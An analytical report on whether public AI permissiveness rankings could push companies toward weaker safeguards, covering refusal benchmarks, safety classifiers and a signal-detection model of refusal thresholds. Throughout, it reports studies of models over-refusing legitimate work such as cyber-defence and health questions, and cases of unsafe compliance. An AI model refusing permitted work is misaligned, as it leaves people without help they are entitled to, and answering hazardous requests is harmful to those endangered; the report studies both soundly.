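# Could Public Permissiveness Rankings Create a Competitive Race Toward Weaker AI Safeguards?

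## What refusals, safeguards and permissiveness rankings are

A refusal is a response in which an AI model, or a filter around it, declines to do what a user asked. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Developers build in refusals because some of what a capable model can produce would help people do serious harm. But a model that refuses too readily turns away people with ordinary questions, and companies face criticism for that too.

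Several public projects now send the same prompts to many models and publish how often each one refuses. A permissiveness ranking places models higher when they refuse less often. Such a ranking might push companies to drop needless caution, but it might also push them to weaken their safeguards against weapons development or damaging cyberattacks.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a network administrator has patched a flaw in the company's server and wants to test the patch. The administrator asks Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Whether the administrator gets an answer depends on the model's training, a filter around the model, a weaker backup model, and who the administrator works for.

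A model's own tendency to decline requests comes largely from a later stage of training, when the developer takes a model that can already produce text and rewards some answers over others. These rewards can make refusals more or less likely. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores for each answer to a harmless prompt: one from a reward model that rates helpfulness, and one from a second model that checks whether the answer is a refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that refusal behavior was more alike within a family of models than between families. They take this as a sign that later training shapes refusals more than a model's size or architecture does, though they had few generations to compare and the differences were not statistically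 significant.

The administrator's request first goes through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so they can flag text that the user never typed. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers blocked only a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June 2026, when Anthropic published the launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the classifiers also covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and the company conceded that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It has since relaxed some of them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable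 5.1*, users may now search for software vulnerabilities with the model but still may not develop exploits, so the classifier should flag the administrator's request.

When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing, and they show a notice naming the model that answered. Exploit-writing requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. The weaker model can give an attacker less help but can still be useful to a harmless user. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, however, and may also refuse. Some requests get no fallback. On Opus 5, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Developers who use a model through the API, which connects it to their own software, get no automatic switch unless they set one up.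 The administrator's request could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app but only a refusal through the API.

The last layer is the customer, because safeguards can vary with who is asking. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life-science organisations, and those that pass get looser safeguards in their own field. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic kept that arrangement for the 5.2 models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If the administrator's employer has passed the vetting, the exploit request may go through. Saying that a model refuses a request therefore means little without specifying the product and the customer.

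### Two kinds of error, and what a refusal rate hides

Over-refusal means refusing a request that should have been answered. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered a clear case in *HealthBench-Psych* while using Claude Opus 4.8 to sort 5,000 invented health conversations by topic. The model repeatedly refused to process one about the best preventive treatment during an anthrax outbreak in rural Mongolia. Unsafe compliance means answering a request that should have been refused. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of a DeepSeek model that was asked a multiple-choice question about which words best describe the mentally ill. Every option was an insult, and the model picked one.

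A safeguard refuses a request when the suspected danger exceeds a set level, called its threshold. How often it makes each type of error depends on that threshold, on how well it tells hazardous requests from harmless ones (its discrimination), and on what people ask.

A contested request is lawful but offends or divides people. One example is asking for a Facebook post for or against the participation of trans women in women's sports. A tester who put 268 such prompts to popular chatbots reported in Big Think that most of them refused very often.

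A hazardous request is one whose answer could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as a request for a way to make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

Dual-use requests have both legitimate and dangerous uses, and the text alone does not show which one the user intends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A pharmacologist and a poisoner might use the same words to ask how to isolate them. The administrator's exploit is another example.

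A single refusal rate combines refusals of hazardous, dual-use and contested requests. Suppose a tester sends two models 100 requests of each kind. The first refuses 90 hazardous requests and 10 dual-use ones. The second refuses 10 hazardous requests, 20 dual-use ones and 70 contested ones. Both models refuse 100 of 300 requests, or 33%, but the second gives dangerous help in response to 90 of the 100 hazardous requests and refuses most requests for political posts.

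Real models differ in much the same way. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied with toxic ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal:

| Model | Unsafe answers to toxic prompts | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
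| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Airavata refuses the most and is still far from safe, while Qwen does well on both refusals and safety. But these are small open models, and the two AI judges that graded the answers often disagreed about which ones were harmful. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covered 72 models and again found no significant correlation overall between the two error rates. Within the model families that rarely did anything dangerous, however, the more cautious versions tended to over-refuse more. Claude Opus 4.6 declined 33.5% of harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9%. A company adjusting its own model may therefore face a trade-off between the two errors, even if a comparison across the whole market doesn't show one.

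Refusals also vary in degree. *Competing Rewards* grades them on a five-step scale, from a direct answer, through hedged or partial help, to a shutdown that lectures the user and blocks even safe related questions. Two testers who start counting responses as refusals at different steps will report different refusal rates for the same model.

### What needless refusals cost

The most detailed evidence comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams there defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so the researchers could count every refusal as a mistake. The conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and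 the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B.

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate was highest for some of the work defenders most need done: 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weak settings before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and 22.7% for vulnerability assessment. Requests to analyse logs, which rarely sound like an attack, drew no refusals.

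Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for other requests. Claiming to have permission also seemed to make refusal more likely. Requests with a phrase like "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% without one, and the rate reached 50% when such a phrase appeared alongside attack vocabulary. When the team removed the claim of permission from refused requests and tried them again, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because the team retried only refused requests, so random variation could turn refusals into answers but not answers into refusals.

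The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and another to predict them from the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of permission. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.83 and the second 0.57, so forbidden words alone don't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful material rather than to what the user was trying to do.

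The exact percentages should be treated with caution, partly because all three models date from 2024, several generations ago. The team detected refusals by matching phrases in the answers. A check against human readers implies that about a third of the flagged refusals were not refusals, so the researchers treat their rates as upper bounds. Campbell's (2026) plain-language summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's figure also includes soft refusals and vague, unhelpful answers.

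A more important limitation for this report is that the data contain no attackers, so we can't tell from them how often the same models would have helped one. It is also not obvious that a model should believe a user who claims to have permission, since an attacker can make the same claim. Verification programmes avoid this problem by checking the customer outside the conversation.

Outright refusals look rare in medicine. Flathers and colleagues tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Most of the Opus refusals were for questions about psychiatric medication or requests written in a clinician's voice. *HealMed* (2026) tested models in nine languages and counted only explicit refusals with no useful content. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of medical questions and GPT-4o declined 0.44%,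 rising to 2% in Zulu.

A rare refusal can still hurt the person who gets it. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people, some of whom used chatbots for mental-health support and some of whom were professionals in the field, and interviewed 16 of them. One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him more tired than when he was young, and it replied that it could not give medical advice. Others described shame, or a feeling of losing a friend. Yet survey participants rated example refusals close to neutral on average, although the examples came from a collection of mostly bad experiences. On a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07.

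The broad new classifiers have blocked some legitimate research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the company still advised against using the model for professional biology research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent evaluators could not fully test Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model.

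Refusals are much more common for political speakers. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 14% of requests about countries that tolerate such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, although the requests came from Australia, where the material is lawful. The Board used few prompts and could not establish the cause.

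### Why people publish rankings, and the question they raise

The people behind permissiveness rankings also tend to care about political and other contested speech. The pseudonymous developer of SpeechMap, one such project, sees these as "discussions that should happen in public, not just inside corporate headquarters", according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tests chatbots on controversial but lawful prompts to learn whether AI will help people reach competing viewpoints. A user who meets a refusal cannot easily tell whether another model would have answered, or whether the same model would have written the flyer about a different president.

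None of this requires anyone to want to make help with weapons easier to get. The question is whether these scores lead companies to weaken their safeguards on hazardous requests, or only to stop refusing requests they should have answered all along. Either change lowers the refusal rate, so telling them apart requires measuring unsafe compliance on hazardous requests. If that rises because of the scores, the rankings have done damage, even if the company didn't intend to loosen those safeguards. The rise could come from spillover, where loosening aimed at harmless or contested requests also increases unsafe compliance on hazardous ones. If unsafe compliance stays the same while over-refusal falls, the rankings have only made the models more useful.

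## What the public rankings measure

Whether a permissiveness ranking can reward unsafe compliance depends on what its prompts ask for and whether a refusal ever counts as correct. The best-known public projects mostly test political speech. None of their public prompts resembles a request for help with a weapon, and a model gets no points for refusing them.

### SpeechMap

The developer known as xlr8harder runs SpeechMap as a volunteer project funded by donations. Its prompts ask models to write contentious speech. According to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots* (2025), the topics range from politics to historical narratives and national symbols. A second AI model labels each answer as complete (the model did the task), evasive (it responded but sidestepped the task) or denial (it refused). A model's score is its percentage of complete answers,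 so an evasive answer lowers the score as much as a refusal. AIM Research reported that when the project launched in April 2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored 96.2%, compared with an average of 71.3%.

SpeechMap tests models on contested requests rather than hazardous ones, so a model's score would be the same whether it answered every question about nerve agents or refused them all.

SpeechMap also gives each company a single score, the SpeechMap Index, which is a six-month exponential moving average. SpeechMap's developer groups the scores of a company's new models by month, then blends each month into a running figure that gives recent releases the most weight. If the developer follows the usual convention for a six-month average, the newest month gets a weight of two sevenths. A company with a steady 90 whose next model scored 60 would then drop to about 81, while one with a steady 40 that released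 a model scoring 90 would climb to about 54. A company that wants a higher ranking can therefore gain a lot from a single permissive release.

xAI led the first edition of the index, with the French company Mistral second. Google was seventh, and OpenAI and Anthropic were 16th and 18th out of 19. Mistral took first place in an update in March 2026, after xAI released a model whose two modes behaved very differently. Grok 4.20 completed 98.2% of the requests when it reasoned before answering and only 62.6% when it did not, as SpeechMap reported. Google DeepMind had risen to third, while Anthropic was 20th. Those standings are older than Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

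SpeechMap's developer, xlr8harder, says the index is meant to follow trends and to encourage companies not to become more restrictive unintentionally. When models from two companies passed 98%, xlr8harder wrote that "SpeechMap's point was never that 100% must be the goal". But a leaderboard still ranks the highest score first. In the same post, xlr8harder wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were scoring poorly and expressed hope that they would improve. xAI has already changed one model after a poor result.

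### How much the judge matters

Until March 2026 the judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The developer replaced it with Grok-4.1-fast, an xAI model, largely to save money. The average cost of judging one model fell from $9.91 to $0.66. The developer also needed a judge whose provider's filters would not block very offensive text. Both OpenAI and xAI are in the ranking, so using either company's model as the judge creates a conflict of interest.

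SpeechMap compared candidates using 400 answers that GPT-4o had already graded. Most candidates agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of them. The developer then reviewed 60 answers on which the candidates broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and changed some of the reference grades. Every candidate matched the new grades more closely. As the developer acknowledged, this was expected because the changes moved the reference grades toward those the candidates had given.

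Grok-4.1-fast then regraded the whole archive of 569,000 answers from 269 models. About 31,000 grades changed, or 5%. Most of the changes were between complete and evasive, with 11,095 answers moving from complete to evasive and 9,637 from evasive to complete. Only 849 moved between complete and denial, so the two judges rarely disagreed about whether a model had done the task or flatly refused it.

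The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall share of complete answers barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%. But Anthropic's index fell from 42.9 to 39.3, the largest change for any company, and its rank dropped from 19th to 20th. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8% on the same answers. An old, small Microsoft model gained more than ten points, and the developer suspects that the new judge is more likely to accept messy answers as complete.

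The new judge shows no clear sign of favouring its maker, xAI. xAI's index moved by no more than a point, and Mistral stayed first. This is weak evidence, though, because most xAI models already scored above 90% and had little room to gain.

The regrading shows that small score changes need careful interpretation. A drop of 3.6 points could look like a company tightening its model, but here the model had not changed. The new judge, Grok-4.1-fast, didn't last long either. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reported that xAI had given less than two weeks' notice that it would retire the model on 15 May. "I will never depend on one of your products again," xlr8harder replied. Replacing the judge could shift the scores again.

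### The Future of Free Speech ranking

The Future of Free Speech published a model ranking in October 2025 that covers much more than refusals. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) scored eight models on "free-speech culture", using 27 questions worth up to 66 points in total. A model's answers to 64 prompts count for up to 16 points, and its company's written rules count for up to another 16. The remaining points cover public commitments to free expression, disclosure about training, openness, transparency toward users, and support for AI literacy and a range of languages.

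Of the 64 prompts, 24 ask for the arguments behind a position and 40 ask for a Facebook post promoting one. Topics include whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory and whether Russia or Ukraine is responsible for the war. The team deliberately left out illegal content, anything that could create legal liability, and content posing existential risks, so the test has no hazardous requests. An answer counted as a refusal if it argued against the requested position, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

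That definition includes responses that a count of outright refusals would miss. *That Violates My Policies*, the full Future of Free Speech report containing the ranking, found that outright refusals had become rare but that models sometimes argued the opposite of what the user wanted.

The published points for the prompts match the share of prompts answered, multiplied by 16. It is therefore easy to separate the effect of refusals from everything else:

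| Model | Prompts answered | Points for prompts (of 16) | All other points (of 50) | Total (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 16.0 | 27 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 12.8 | 27 | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73% | 11.7 | 27 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 14.6 | 24 | 38.6 |
| Llama 4 | 95% | 15.2 | 23 | 38.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 95% | 15.2 | 15 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 80% | 12.8 | 8 | 20.8 |
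| Qwen3-235B | 53% | 8.5 | 6 | 14.5 |

Grok, GPT-5 and Claude tie at 27 points on everything except the prompts, so the order of the top three depends only on refusals. If Claude had answered all 64 prompts, it would have shared first place. Refusals matter less elsewhere in the table. Mistral answered 95% of the prompts but came sixth because it scored nothing for public commitments, disclosure about training or openness.

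Some places in the ranking are close to random. The team sent each prompt to each model only once, and one prompt is worth a quarter of a point. Claude finished a tenth of a point ahead of Gemini, so a different result on one prompt could have reversed their order.

Most of the refusals were of requests for Facebook posts. Claude answered every request for arguments but only 58% of the requests for posts, and GPT-5 answered 68% of the requests for posts. Only the two Chinese models refused any requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

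Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues give models no credit for refusing a prompt, but they accept that safeguards are "both natural and necessary" and give companies credit for rules that define what they forbid and explain why. Their scoring also seems to have rewarded having no rule more than having a vague one. xAI was the only one of the eight companies with no policy on hate speech or disinformation, yet it received 11 of the 16 points for written rules, four more than any other company.

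The team had run a smaller test on three of the companies in February 2024. The share of prompts answered rose between the two tests from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues conclude that companies can answer more lawful requests "without compromising safety". They may well be right, but their test can't show it because it included no prompts that any well-behaved model is expected to refuse. A company that had loosened all its safeguards could have made the same gains.

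### The Oversight Board's study

The Oversight Board wanted to know whether models refuse more political criticism when the target is a government that punishes its critics. It did not set out to rank companies. In March 2026 its researchers sent ten models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeated each request five times, and collected 13,524 answers. They asked for critical flyers and poems, which models refused more often for restrictive places (34%) than for permissive ones (14%). They also asked for yes-or-no opinions and for material about political violence.

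A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal, and so did a poem that said nothing bad about its target. Automated classifiers sorted most of the responses and matched human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 27.

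The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4) refused 16% of the requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24%, and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group. Claude wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping, and some of its refusals cited a general rule against flyers about political leaders.

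A model looks good here if it refuses requests about different governments at similar rates, even if those rates are high. GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of the requests and showed almost no gap. A company could also close its gap by refusing more requests for flyers about Trump. The Oversight Board would be unlikely to welcome that, because its complaint is that a protester in Brisbane may get less help against the Chinese government than against a democratic one.

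The violence prompts come closest to requests a model might be right to refuse. One asked for a reasoned argument justifying violence against a leader or institution, and another asked for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. Models refused 94% of these requests about permissive places and 92% about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused least often, at 72% and 73%.

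The Board reports these figures without marking either response as correct, which is probably wise. It has told Meta in past cases to remove posts that incite violence, but whether one may kill a tyrant is an old question in political philosophy. These requests are not hazardous in the way that requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks are, because a limerick gives an attacker no practical help.

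The results are limited as evidence about companies for two reasons. The researchers sent prompts directly to the underlying models and switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so the results may not match what people see in a chatbot. And Meta, whose Llama model was tested, funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, though the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

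### The UGI leaderboard

UGI stands for Uncensored General Intelligence. A pseudonymous user, DontPlanToEnd, runs the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and was still updating it in mid-2026. Olga's *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer* describes two scores. The UGI score measures how much a model knows about sensitive or controversial subjects, and the W/10 score measures how willing it is to engage with them. The distinction is useful because a model can be willing to answer a question but know little about the subject.

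UGI's questions are secret so that developers can't train their models on them. As a result, outsiders can't check how many of the questions are hazardous or what the best answers contain. A test of "uncensored" knowledge could easily include some dangerous material. If UGI does, it directly rewards unsafe compliance by giving models points for supplying that material.

Even so, the leaderboard seems unlikely to put pressure on the largest companies. It serves people looking for uncensored models, many of which are hobbyists' modifications. People who can remove an open-weight model's refusals themselves don't need the company that released it to loosen it first. For example, someone recently asked DontPlanToEnd to test a version of Google's Gemma 4 labelled "OBLITERATED", apparently altered to remove its refusals.

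### A ranking that rewards caution

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses public comparison to push companies toward stronger safeguards. The institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety. In its summary, it says it hopes to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

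The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence up to 3 June and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each of six areas, then averages the six results.

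This is how five companies compare across the rankings:

| Company | SpeechMap Index, first edition (19 companies) | Future of Free Speech, October 2025 (8 models) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (9 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18th | 3rd | 1st (C+) |
| OpenAI | 16th | 2nd | 2nd (C) |
| Google | 7th | 4th | 3rd (C) |
| xAI | 1st | 1st | 7th (F) |
| Mistral | 2nd | 6th | 9th (F) |

The reviewers' reasons don't support the conclusion that permissive companies are unsafe, even though the first and last columns look almost like opposites. They faulted Mistral for having no published safety framework and for weak results on safety benchmarks. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. A company could fix nearly all of these problems and still let its models write contentious Facebook posts.

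Other companies also break the pattern. Google had reached third place on SpeechMap by March and also ranks third for safety. Alibaba's Qwen refused more of the Future of Free Speech prompts than any other model, yet the company's safety grade is a D-.

A refusal can earn credit in this index, but nobody can calculate how much because the reviewers choose their own weights. Only four of the 37 indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, and one of those, from the Center for AI Safety, covers resistance to misuse and "appropriate refusals". The overall grade also combines the behavior of models with corporate governance and public policy, so readers can't use it to find out how often a company's model would help someone build a weapon.

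According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the index's reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index's method penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. The institute concedes that it relies mostly on what companies publish and can't verify their claims, so a company that does good safety work but writes little about it could get a poor grade.

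It is also unclear whether the index changes what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and noted that more than half of them (five of nine) had answered it. But answering a survey does not show that a company has strengthened its safeguards, and xAI, which had answered in the past, did not answer this time.

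## Two ways to lower a refusal rate

A company can lower its model's refusal rate by raising the threshold at which a safeguard refuses, or by improving the safeguard so that it misclassifies fewer harmless requests as dangerous. Raising the threshold lets more hazardous requests through, which the second method can avoid. A ranking that counts only refusals doesn't show which method the company used.

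Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two ways of lowering a refusal rate. Radar researchers developed it in the 1940s to describe how an operator decides whether a faint signal is an aircraft or noise, and psychologists later adopted it to study human judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose a safeguard gives every request an imperfect danger score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold, t. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0, and those of hazardous requests follow one with a higher average, d. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

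The distance d measures discrimination. If d is 0, the two curves coincide and the safeguard does no better than refusing at random. If d is 2, a randomly chosen hazardous request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 92% of the time, and if d is 3, about 98% of the time.

At the starting values of d = 2 and t = 1, the threshold is one standard deviation above the harmless average and one standard deviation below the hazardous average. In a normal distribution, 15.9% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the average, and another 15.9% lie more than one below it. The safeguard therefore refuses 15.9% of harmless requests and answers 15.9% of hazardous ones.

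The company now wants fewer refusals. It could raise the threshold t to 1.5 and change nothing else, or it could build a better safeguard, with d = 3, and set its threshold to 1.5 as well.

| Safeguard | Harmless requests refused | Hazardous requests answered | Refusals on a test that is half hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (d = 2, t = 1) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Higher threshold (d = 2, t = 1.5) | 6.7% | 30.9% | 37.9% |
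| Better discrimination (d = 3, t = 1.5) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

Raising the refusal threshold and improving discrimination produce the same score on a test made up only of harmless prompts, but the higher threshold lets through more than four times as many hazardous requests.

Adding hazardous prompts makes the problem worse if every refusal still counts against the model. On a test where half the prompts are hazardous, the company that raised its threshold for refusing cuts its refusal rate from 50% to 37.9%. The company that more than halved both of its error rates still refuses 50% of prompts, so its score does not improve.

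Real models can come close to such a tie. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, a ranking by over-refusal alone would put DeepSeek-R1-7B just ahead of Qwen-2.5-7B, even though DeepSeek gave unsafe answers far more often.

### What moves the threshold and what improves discrimination

Anyone who knows what shares of hazardous and harmless requests a model refuses can run the calculation backwards to find d and t. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did this for 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They kept the test requests fixed and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Some prompts told the model to answer directly where possible, some told it to refuse anything that might enable harm, and others set different priorities, such as asking about unclear intent.

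Discrimination differed greatly between models, from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the system prompt had little effect on discrimination but did shift the threshold for refusing. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts, by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation. At the average discrimination (d) of about 2.4, switching from refusal prompts to answering prompts would cut refusals of harmless requests from roughly 7% to 4%, and raise the share of hazardous requests that the model doesn't refuse from roughly 19% to 26%. More detailed instructions made the models refuse more but didn't reliably improve discrimination.

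Not all of those unrefused requests got a dangerous answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals, so a model that offered a safe alternative or asked a clarifying question was counted as not refusing. The scores of the strongest models are also rough, because cost limited Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to 28–30 requests each. Still, a system prompt is about the easiest thing for a company to change after a bad headline, and these results suggest that changing it mostly trades one error for the other.

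*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a real filter at different thresholds. Stricter settings let fewer harmful prompts through and blocked more legitimate ones, as the theory predicts, but the size of the trade-off depended on the test. The filter gave high danger scores to prompts from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, so changing the threshold made less difference there. Harmful prompts from another set, XSTest, scored lower on average, and changing the threshold affected them more. A company could therefore loosen its filter, retest it on obviously harmful prompts, and truthfully report that it still blocked almost as many of them.

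*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that ordinary safety training also tends to move refusals of truly toxic prompts and refusals of prompts that only look toxic up and down together. The two kinds of prompt push the model's parameters in similar directions, so teaching a model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the unnecessary refusals to harmless phrases in the harmful training examples, because the model learns to refuse those phrases too.

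Both papers report that better-designed training reduces over-refusal without giving up safety. The method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage that trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several training methods on 500 ordinary requests and a standard set of harmful ones. Among existing methods, SafeChain reduced refusals of ordinary requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones, while R2D refused most harmful requests but often refused many ordinary ones too. The paper's own method performed well on both sets, though it still over-refused noticeably in some settings.

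Anthropic has made the same kind of improvement in a commercial system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifier systems set to refuse the same share of a collection of ordinary chats, 0.1%, so they would be rated equal on a count of refusals. The older system checked questions and answers separately, while the newer one read each answer alongside its question. Testers trying to break through them found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, about half the rate.

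One group had only two vulnerabilities, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The later results are stronger. After further changes, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers, and was the hardest to break of the systems the team tested.

Better discrimination is more expensive, though. The newer system in the first comparison cost about 50% more to run than the older one, and the team needed further research to reduce that cost. Raising a threshold costs nothing and takes effect immediately.

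Combining detectors can improve discrimination. If two filters with discriminations d₁ and d₂ draw on independent information, the best possible combination has a discrimination of √(d₁² + d₂²), as Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*. Two filters with d = 2 could together reach 2.83, most of the improvement in the worked example. The gain is smaller if one filter passes on only a yes or no, and there is little gain if both filters make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues improved discrimination this way by pairing a separate classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity and takes little compute, because the two seemed to pick up different signs of harm.

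Dual-use requests limit how well any filter can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, because malicious and legitimate users can send identical text. Only information from outside the request, such as customer vetting, can help tell these users apart.

### Where a company would set the threshold

The model also shows how far pressure to refuse less should move a company's threshold. Let p be the share of requests that are hazardous. Let C_refuse be what it costs the company to refuse a harmless request rather than answer it, and C_comply what it costs the company to answer a hazardous request rather than refuse it. The average cost per request is then:

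(1 − p) · C_refuse · (share of harmless requests above t) + p · C_comply · (share of hazardous requests below t)

Raising t slightly saves some needless refusals and adds some unsafe answers. The saving is proportional to (1 − p) · C_refuse · f(t), where f is the height of the bell curve, and the added cost to p · C_comply · f(t − d). The best threshold is where the two are equal:

f(t − d) / f(t) = (1 − p) · C_refuse / (p · C_comply)

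Because f(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), the left side simplifies to e^(dt − d²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

**t\* = d/2 + (1/d) · ln[(1 − p) · C_refuse / (p · C_comply)]**

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same rule for a person making a yes-or-no judgement, but measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves.

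These are costs from the company's point of view, so C_comply includes harm to other people only as far as the company cares about it or expects to be held accountable for it.

The starting point in the example, t = 1 with d = 2, is the best choice when the logarithm is zero. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, this happens when the company considers one unsafe answer 999 times as bad as one needless refusal. If it considered the two equally bad, its best threshold would be about 4.45, and the safeguard would answer more than 99% of hazardous requests. A company that considers unsafe answers bad enough will knowingly refuse some harmless requests, as Anthropic does with what it calls a "safety margin".

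Suppose that a poor ranking doubles C_refuse, the weight given to over-refusal. This adds ln 2 to the logarithm, so t\* rises by ln 2/d, regardless of the weight on unsafe answers and the share of hazardous requests. Halving the weight on unsafe answers would have the same effect. With d = 2, the threshold rises from 1 to about 1.35. The safeguard then refuses 8.9% of harmless requests instead of 15.9%, but it answers 25.7% of hazardous requests instead of 15.9%.

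With d = 3, the same pressure moves the threshold from 1.5 to about 1.73, and the share of hazardous requests answered rises from 6.7% to 10.2%. With d = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.5, that share rises from 30.9% to 57.7%. The same pressure therefore does the most damage where a safeguard is worst at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones, most obviously with dual-use requests.

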